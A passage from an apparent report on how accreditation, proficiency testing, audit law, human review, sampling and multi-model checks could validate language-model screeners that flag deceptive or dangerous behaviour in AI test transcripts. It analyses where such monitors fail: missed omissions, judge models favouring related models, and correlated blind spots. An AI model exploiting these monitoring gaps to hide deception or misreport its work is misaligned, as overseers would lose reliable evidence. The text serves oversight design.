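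UKAS and DAkkS distinguish three uses of AI: administrative support, advice, and attempts to delegate decisions. Translating an internal email counts as administrative support, but translating technical documents that an assessor will use does not. Advisory systems need validation and competent people who can recognize errors. UKAS and DAkkS don't allow an AI system, however good, to make the final decision on conformity (whether a product or organization meets the requirements).

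The screener could stay within that limit by helping to gather the evidence, while a person reviews it and signs the conclusion that the tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. But the reviewer's only practical way to judge the 9,850 passes would be the screener's validation record. The signature would satisfy the rule without adding much protection, so an accreditation body should spend most of its visit on that record.

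### Proficiency testing

In proficiency testing, several laboratories test the same samples and an organizer compares their results. ISO/IEC 17043 contains the requirements for organizers. The usual way to compare results is a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{pt}$ is the assigned value (the organizer's best estimate of the correct result), and $\sigma_{pt}$ is the standard deviation the organizer has chosen for judging results. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score of 3 or more in either direction means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong, and anything in between is a warning. Scores from repeated rounds can also reveal drift, such as a move from 0 to −1 to −1.8, even when every score is satisfactory.

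Suppose five laboratories screen the same 1,000 transcripts, each with its usual tool and procedure, and report how many are dangerous. The organizer sets $\sigma_{pt}$ at 4. It has no labels of its own, so it uses the median of their counts, 50, as the assigned value. Laboratory E's screener uses a different language model from the other four.

| Laboratory | Dangerous transcripts reported | z-score if the assigned value is the median, 50 | z-score if the organizer knows there are 70 |
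|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | −0.75 | −5.75 |
| B | 52 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| C | 50 | 0 | −5 |
| D | 49 | −0.25 | −5.25 |
| E | 66 | 4 | −1 |

If the organizer scores the laboratories against the median, E fails and the other four do very well. If the organizer instead planted the dangerous behaviour and knows that 70 transcripts contain it, only E passes. The other four share a blind spot, perhaps because they use the same model, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it. Chemists face the same risk when every laboratory uses the same flawed method, but they can often prepare a sample that contains a known amount of lead. The organizer of a screening test can do something similar only for the kinds of dangerous behaviour it knows how to stage.

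The total can also be misleading. A laboratory that finds 25 of 50 dangerous transcripts and wrongly reports 25 harmless ones as dangerous would get a perfect z-score of 0. The organizer should therefore ask for a verdict on every transcript and score misses and false alarms separately.

Transcripts have one advantage as proficiency test samples, which is that copies of a text file are identical and don't decay. The organizer of a proficiency test for water has to show that every bottle contains the same amount of lead and that the amount won't change in transit. However, transcripts can leak into a model's training data. A laboratory that recognizes a proficiency test can also give it unusual care, for instance by having two people reread everything the screener passed.

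### Who accredits the accreditors

Most countries with an accreditation system have a national body that accredits laboratories. In a peer evaluation, assessors from other accreditation bodies examine its procedures and go along on some of its laboratory visits. Bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each member accepts the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own.

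Regional groups organize much of this. For example, APAC describes itself in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* as the recognized group for Asia and the Pacific. These groups are also evaluated. There used to be two global organizations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF mainly for certifiers. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, dates ILAC to 1977 and IAF to 1993. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on January 1, 2026, and IAF (2026) says the new organization's single arrangement will cover everything the old arrangements did.

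A screening laboratory in Singapore could therefore, in principle, produce results that a regulator in Germany accepts without assessing the laboratory again. This is convenient for international safety cases, but if one national body accredits a weak screening laboratory, regulators in every member country may rely on its reports. Other accreditation bodies might catch the mistake if their assessors know how to judge a screener's validation, but few are likely to have much experience of that yet.

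### The AI institutes' joint tests

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. Their closest equivalent to proficiency testing is a series of joint exercises. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes to work out how to test a model together. One aim of the second, held in February 2025, was to compare AI evaluators with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

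The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other language models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries reviewed the judgments in their own languages. On average, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. The two judges also differed notably from each other. The participants concluded that such judges could not yet reliably replace human evaluators for this work.

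A judge that disagrees with people on 23% of agent runs could miss a larger share of the unsafe ones. If people consider 60 of 100 runs unsafe, and the judge disagrees only by passing 23 of those, it misses 38% of the unsafe runs. The exercise's summary doesn't separate unsafe runs that were passed from safe runs that were failed, so the judges' miss rates are unknown. The judges are also anonymous and probably out of date, so a developer can't use the figures to determine whether its own screener would do better.

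In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams ran baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then varied one setting at a time. One model became less accurate as the randomness setting rose, while the other barely changed. The agents encountered bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Two laboratories could therefore get different results for the same model because one has buggier test computers. If the laboratories run the model themselves, the "sample" includes the test environment and settings, and is much less stable than a set of transcripts.

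The institutes were developing methods together. This wasn't proficiency testing in the strict sense, and they didn't present it as such. Each country reviewed results in its own language, so a difference between the French and Korean results could come from the agents, the judges, the translations or the reviewers. To separate these causes, every laboratory would have to judge the same transcripts on its own. The summary doesn't report how often the institutes would disagree if they did.

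Laboratories that use AI assessors would first have to agree on what they are measuring, a problem that laboratories testing for lead in water don't have. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), introducing a later joint evaluation of data leaks, warn that automated and human assessments may be inconsistent because of "differing opinions on a task and its context". If one laboratory counts an agent's careless disclosure of a phone number as a leak and another doesn't, their z-scores will differ even if both apply their definitions perfectly.

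### Accreditation for bodies that audit AI management

One part of AI assurance, the certification of AI management systems, has its own accreditation standard, ISO/IEC 42006. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. The standard sets requirements for the bodies that certify them, and accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier's auditors understand AI well enough.

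Certification would help little in judging the transcript screener. A certifier might confirm that a developer has a procedure for validating its AI tools and that staff follow it, but a testing laboratory would be the one to check whether the screener catches 95% of deception. A developer could truthfully advertise a certificate from an accredited certifier even if nobody outside the company had tested its screener.

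### What new American rules require of auditors' tools

Illinois has the strictest of the new rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be demonstrably competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

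The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, and its report has to describe the audit's methodology and list the people involved. The audit provisions don't mention the auditor's software. An auditor that screened records with a language model might have to say so under methodology, but the act doesn't clearly require it to report the model's miss rate. The act also lets developers forbid auditors from copying or removing material. An auditor under that restriction might be unable to send records to its own AI tool, and might have to use one on the developer's premises, possibly the developer's own tool.

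Outsiders may not learn much about the tool either. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

California is regulating AI auditors as a profession. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. SB 813 concerns organizations that check AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Only a person, partnership or corporation can be an AI auditor, so a language model can't register.

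AB 1405 comes closest to requiring evidence about tools. Auditors must list any accreditations they hold and submit an operating procedure that describes the basis for any claims about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their protocols. An auditor that advertises a screener with 95% sensitivity would presumably have to explain where that figure comes from, though it may redact trade secrets. An auditor that makes no such claims wouldn't need to give such an explanation. The auditor's report must also describe the limits of the audit, including material gaps in the evidence, which could reasonably cover transcripts that nobody read. However, registration isn't accreditation, and the state must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse registered auditors.

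The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company has committed to having an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method, and leaves standards to later meetings between the companies.

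The accord could still lead to tests of AI evidence tools, because much of the companies' monitoring now depends on them. For example, to judge whether OpenAI's detection works, an outside evaluator would have to find out how often the company's automated investigators miss real violations. The evaluator might well use another language model to do this, and the accord has no requirements for that model.

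### A first accreditation for transcript screening

An accreditation body could start with a behaviour that is easier to assess, such as an agent deleting files without permission. Laboratories could agree on what counts as unauthorized deletion much more readily than on what counts as deception, and the computer's logs would provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. An independent organizer could stage the behaviour in new transcripts for each round of proficiency testing, so that it knew the correct answers and laboratories couldn't benefit from copies of earlier transcripts. The organizer should include some subtle cases and publish results separately for each underlying language model, so that shared weaknesses are easier to see.

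AI develops so quickly that a laboratory may want to replace its screener's language model several times a year, which makes it impractical to tie accreditation to one screener. Accreditation bodies can already accommodate frequent changes by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods without asking for approval each time, once the body's assessors have examined how it validates changes. UKAS already expects a new validation whenever a change affects the original one. Under a flexible scope, the body's assessors would judge whether the laboratory can tell a good screener from a bad one. They could test this by giving the laboratory a deliberately weakened screener and checking whether its validation procedure rejects the screener.

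## When can checking the output replace qualifying the tool?

A developer could avoid qualifying its screener if somebody checked the screener's output instead. Aviation exempts tools on this basis, and EASA suggests the same for AI tools if the check is full and independent. The exemption suits language models well, because nobody has to understand how the model reached its answer. It works under three conditions:

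1. The check covers everything the safety case relies on.
2. The check costs less than doing the work without the tool.
3. The check does not depend on the tool.

EASA's wording contains the first and third conditions. The second is practical, since a developer gains nothing from a tool if checking its output takes as long as doing the work without it. A developer in that position will be tempted to check only part of the output, which would violate the first condition.

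### Outputs that are easy to check

In a formal proof, every step follows one of a fixed set of logical rules, so a program can check the proof. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the software around the screener never records a refusal as a pass. A language model might fail hundreds of times before it finds a valid proof. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so the developer has to trust only the checker, which can be a few thousand lines of code. Checking a proof is also usually much faster than finding one.

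A person still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. If the language model also wrote the statement, it may have correctly proved something weaker, such as that the software never records a *timeout* as a pass. The checker may also contain bugs, as Coq does. A language model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is probably more likely to trigger a bug than an engineer is by accident, but the developer can run the proof through a second, separately written checker with little extra work.

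Running a test can settle a claim that a fault exists. If an AI reviewer reports that a braking program crashes when the speed reading is negative, an engineer can check in a minute by entering a negative speed, without having to trust the reviewer. But if a model writes 50 tests and the program passes them all, running them again confirms only those 50 passes and doesn't show that the program has no faults.

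Citations are similar. Opening a cited report shows whether it exists and supports the sentence, but not whether the model left out a contrary report. This can take a long time, because a large safety case may refer to hundreds of documents. Yu and colleagues mention one for air traffic control that refers to nearly 400, which would take about 67 hours to check at ten minutes each. If the model has to quote the passage it relies on, ordinary software can confirm that the passage is in the document, and a person only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

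The screener's flags are easy to check for the same reason. A flag is a claim that a transcript contains something dangerous, and if the screener quotes the passage, a reader can often confirm the danger in a minute or two.

### Why omissions are harder to check

When a model's output says that something exists, it can include an example for an engineer to check. No example can show that a hazard analysis includes every serious hazard. One overlooked hazard would disprove that claim, but to confirm it, an engineer has to search for hazards, which is the original work. Similarly, a reader can confirm that a transcript is harmless only by reading it. Both checks fail the second condition. If the engineer saves time by starting from the model's list, the check fails the third condition as well.

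AI-written safety documents often leave things out. When Wu and colleagues tested models on hazard analysis for cars, the models often named the malfunction correctly but omitted a bend in the road, a slippery surface or poor visibility, which affect how dangerous the malfunction is. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that experts found no critical regulatory errors in AI-written summaries of drug studies, but that the summaries lacked so much information, including group sizes, doses and control group results, that they were unsuitable for submission. Those experts presumably knew what such a document must contain, whereas nobody has a complete list of a new system's hazards to check an analysis against.

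A second language model may not find the omissions either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes like those AI "scribes" write from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. Eight versions of an AI judge compared the notes with the transcript of the consultation.

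The judges rated the flawed copy below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge to look for missing information and combining eight answers helped a little, but no version could reliably tell whether a note had an omission when it saw that note alone. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check.

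Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note gave better results. The model checks whether each fact is present instead of answering a single question about whether anything is missing. Even so, one version caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught 36.9%, with a rate of 6.2%.

These figures may understate what current models can do, because the eight judges had to answer without reasoning first and a judge from another model family did somewhat better. But *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Several frontier models and two commercial review tools together caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

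Checking reported omissions can also waste a lot of time. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of notes from three commercial scribes, searched for possible errors and then verified them. Only 6.1% of the suspected omissions were real, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. If an AI reviewer of hazard analyses did no better, engineers would investigate about 16 reported omissions to find one hazard that was actually missing.

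A developer could apply listing and checking to the screener by having it quote the most suspicious passage in the transcript for each dangerous behaviour on its list and explain why that passage is acceptable. A person can read ten quotations much faster than a 20,000-word conversation. Checking the quotations would reveal whether the screener had misjudged a passage it quoted, but not whether there was a more suspicious passage that it failed to quote.

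### Putting a human in the loop

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each output. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and experiments on automation bias support the warning. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people may follow incorrect advice or miss problems the tool didn't flag. Someone who approves the screener's passes could easily make the second mistake.

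One experiment, by Biro and colleagues, closely resembles the review of AI-written safety documents. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 AI-drafted replies to patients to edit before sending, and four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average and that only one physician dealt with all four. According to a summary by epocrates, 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share the models' particular weakness, but they missed most errors of both kinds.

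Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

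Training in how to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians given recommendations with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT.

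Other studies found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was probably higher.

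A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't. The physicians were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in one.

Much of the difference between studies may come from how hard the output is to check. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count.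 Recognizing deception in a transcript is more like applying those rules than spotting a wrong digit. Human approval therefore works best on outputs that are easy to check anyway, and is least reliable for verdicts like "harmless".

Workers in the same experiment rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct value themselves, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A developer should therefore choose some sceptical reviewers and make rejecting a pass as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written report, reviewers will probably approve too much.

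Reviewers can also decide for themselves before they see the tool's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but for the screener it means reading the whole transcript. Warning reviewers when an answer looks doubtful takes less of their time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, such warnings and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy together raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. But the warnings came from three other language models, and a developer that relied on them would have to justify trusting those models too.

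### Reading a sample of the passed transcripts

People can read a random sample of the transcripts the screener passed without seeing its reasons. Their check is then independent, but most of the passed transcripts remain unread, so the developer still has to qualify the screener. The results from the sample can be part of the evidence for qualifying it.

Suppose the screener passes 9,700 of the 10,000 transcripts. Staff read 200 of the passed transcripts, which takes about 33 hours, and find nothing dangerous. The formula for planted faults then lets the developer claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.5% of the passed transcripts are dangerous, which could still be about 145 transcripts.

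Now suppose that 11 of the passes are dangerous, as in the earlier estimate of the screener's misses. The chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{9700}\right)^{11}$$

For a sample of 200, this is about 80%, so staff will probably find nothing. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, they must read about 2,300 transcripts. The number depends heavily on how many dangerous transcripts there are:

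| Dangerous transcripts among the 9,700 passes | Chance that a sample of 200 contains at least one | Transcripts to read for a 95% chance of meeting one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9,215 | 1,536 hours |
| 11 | 20% | about 2,300 | about 385 hours |
| 50 | 65% | about 560 | about 94 hours |
| 145 | 95% | about 200 | about 33 hours |

The top row matters most for a safety case that claims the model did nothing dangerous. Staff would have to read nearly everything to have a good chance of finding a single exception, so the screener would save almost no work.

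These figures assume that readers recognize every dangerous transcript they read. If they recognize only 60%, they need to read about 3,850 transcripts instead of 2,300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 11. Readers may also pay less attention if they know that the screener has already passed every transcript. To counter this, the developer can mix in unmarked transcripts, including some that the screener flagged and some with planted dangerous behaviour. Readers then can't assume that a transcript is harmless, and the developer learns how many dangerous ones they miss.

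Staff can save time by concentrating on riskier tests. Suppose 8 of the 11 dangerous transcripts come from 1,000 tests in which the model had access to real passwords. If staff read about 310 of those 1,000 transcripts, they have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the 8. The developer should choose the group by the type of test, not by the screener's confidence, because otherwise the check would depend on the tool being checked. Finding no dangerous transcripts in this group would also reveal little about the other 8,700 passes.

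Finding even one dangerous transcript in a random sample of 200 would be much more informative than finding none. It would suggest that roughly 50 of the 9,700 transcripts the screener passed are dangerous, though the true number could be very different. The developer would have to withdraw the claim that the model did nothing dangerous, then find out why the screener missed the transcript and whether it missed others like it.

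## Do several AI tools check one another independently?

Reading the passed transcripts takes people so long that a developer will be tempted to give the work to a second language model. If each model misses 10% of dangerous transcripts and their misses are unrelated, the pair will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. But in most studies, language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated.

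### What a second check is worth

Engineers often protect a system by installing spares. If an aircraft has three pumps and one wears out, the other two will probably keep working. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't automatically carry over to software, which fails because of design faults rather than wear. Three copies of a program all contain the same design faults.

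Some engineers have separate teams write different programs for the same job to prevent common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes two or more checks fail together. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors control the slats and flaps (movable surfaces on the wings), and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share $p$ of faults, and the correlation between their misses is $r$. The share that both miss is

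$$\text{joint miss rate} = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the joint miss rate when misses are unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap. With $p = 0.1$, the joint miss rate is 1% if $r = 0$ and 5.5% if $r = 0.5$. If the first screener misses 10 of 100 dangerous transcripts, the second screener catches nine of those 10 when the misses are unrelated, but only four or five when $r = 0.5$.

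Correlation matters even more for accurate tools. If each screener misses 1% and $r$ is 0.5, the pair misses about 0.5%, 50 times the rate if their misses were unrelated.

The formula assumes that people read a transcript if either screener flags it, so a second screener also adds false alarms. If each screener wrongly flags 2% of harmless transcripts, adding the second could raise the number of false alarms from 200 to nearly 400 and take another 33 hours of staff time.

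### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The researchers compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

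Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes were errors of reasoning. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

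Knight and Leveson concluded that diversity may improve reliability less than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stressed that they had tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

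Diversity still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131, about one-third as many. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. For two screeners, the specification is the list of dangerous behaviours. If its definition of deception is ambiguous, both models may misread it in the same way.

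### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

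Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models and adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, better screening models will miss fewer transcripts that should be flagged, but they will be worse at catching the ones other models miss.

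Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much evidence a panel of models provides. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar{r}$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{r}}$$

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

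The models Kohli tested are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better answer in each pair. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was only 0.07.

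The figure of 0.56 may be too high, because wrong labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each make real mistakes on 3% of pairs, independently and at random. Both will usually disagree with a wrong label, so each appears wrong 7.7% of the time, and the correlation between their apparent errors is 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed their estimate, but they report this check for five small models, each run with two prompt styles. Those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few extra label errors made little difference. Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench, which Hossain and colleagues used, because models had supplied some of its labels.

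A low correlation between two models on one task is weak evidence about their correlation on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In Kohli's panel, which used different versions and tasks, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60.

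### Models that grade their own or similar output

A frontier developer may well build its screener on the model being tested or a closely related one. In that case, even a single screener is not fully independent of what it screens.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that graded medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so anonymous transcripts would be a weak safeguard. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges follow detailed marking criteria.

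The bias also extends to models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

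A judge model may appear to favor related models partly because their answers are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of frontier judges scoring their own families leniently, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant bias in three model families. A developer can't assume that its screener is or isn't biased toward related models, so it should measure the screener's miss rate on transcripts from both related and unrelated models.

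### What a buyer can find out

Two tools can share errors for several reasons, and a buyer can observe only some of them:

| What the tools share | Why they may miss the same things | What the buyer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither model has seen much of some kind of deception | Very little, unless the developers publish the data |
| Distillation (training one model on another's output) | The second model learns the first one's mistakes | Only what the developers disclose |
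| Developer | The models may have the same base model or training methods | The name, if the vendor reveals which model its tool uses |
| Prompt | Both models follow the same ambiguous definition | Everything, if the buyer writes the prompts |
| Reference set | People adjusted both tools until they did well on the same cases | Its own set, and whatever vendors reveal about theirs |

Different brand names are weak evidence of independence. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between families, so using models from different families reduces the overlap in errors but still leaves a lot of it. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most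 correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies.

Changing the prompt usually helps even less. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels had almost no effect on Kohli's panel, and asking the models to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.46. A buyer can still remove ambiguities from the prompt, but shouldn't count two prompts for one model as two independent checks.

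Outsiders sometimes lack the data to tell whether AI tools check one another independently. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI reviews of AI-written code but couldn't assess shared failures, because the data didn't identify the underlying models or the true defects. A buyer should therefore insist on knowing the exact model behind each tool and on running the tools on cases with known answers.

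### Measuring the overlap

The developer can run both screeners on the same dangerous transcripts from its reference set and count how many both miss. Suppose there are 200, each screener misses 20, and both miss 11. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, whereas unrelated misses would give 1%, or two transcripts. Solving the formula for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{0.055 - 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

With only 11 shared misses, the true joint miss rate could be from about 3% to 10%. Staff should also reread those 11 transcripts, because any that are actually harmless would inflate the correlation, as wrong labels can on a benchmark.

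Overall agreement is the wrong measure of independence. Goel and colleagues note that two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of cases by chance. When faults are rare, overall agreement is almost useless for detecting shared misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are dangerous, each screener misses 10 of them, and each independently flags a random 2% of the harmless ones. If the two screeners share only one miss, they agree on 95.9% of transcripts. If they share all 10, they agree on 96.1%. A correlation between *all* errors has a similar problem, because most of the errors are false alarms.

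For tools that write longer answers, it also matters whether two tools make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts only cases where both models give the same wrong answer. That is sensible for hazard analyses, since two different wrong causes would at least alert an engineer. The distinction doesn't apply when two screeners both wrongly pass an item, because their answers always match.

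Pairwise figures aren't enough to determine how often three or more tools all miss the same case. Suppose three screeners each miss 10 of 100 dangerous transcripts, and any two share two misses. All three may miss the same two transcripts, or they may have no misses common to all three. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

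The safest approach is to test the whole combination as one tool. To claim a joint miss rate below 1%, the developer needs at least one screener to flag each of 299 dangerous transcripts in a row, the same number as for one screener. The developer could use far fewer transcripts by measuring a 10% miss rate for each of two screeners and multiplying the rates, but this assumes that the screeners' misses are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

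### A second model or a different kind of check?

If two screeners each miss 10% of dangerous transcripts and $r$ is 0.5, the second misses 55% of what the first missed. A check that caught only 45% of dangerous transcripts would be just as useful if its misses were unrelated to the first screener's. A fairly crude method can therefore add as much as a second frontier model.

For example, if a model reports that all of a program's tests passed, an ordinary script can check the report against the computer's log. The script doesn't need to recognize deception, so a persuasive explanation that gets past both language models won't affect it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues similarly that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can compare AI-written code only with itself.

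People can also catch problems that several models miss. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on instruction files for coding agents, where human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns. All three AI reviewers missed at least 86% of them. Among the concerns that all three missed and whose outcome was recorded, the files' authors had acted on 71%, so most were not trivial. Because the comparison covers only concerns that people raised, it can't show how much people overlooked.

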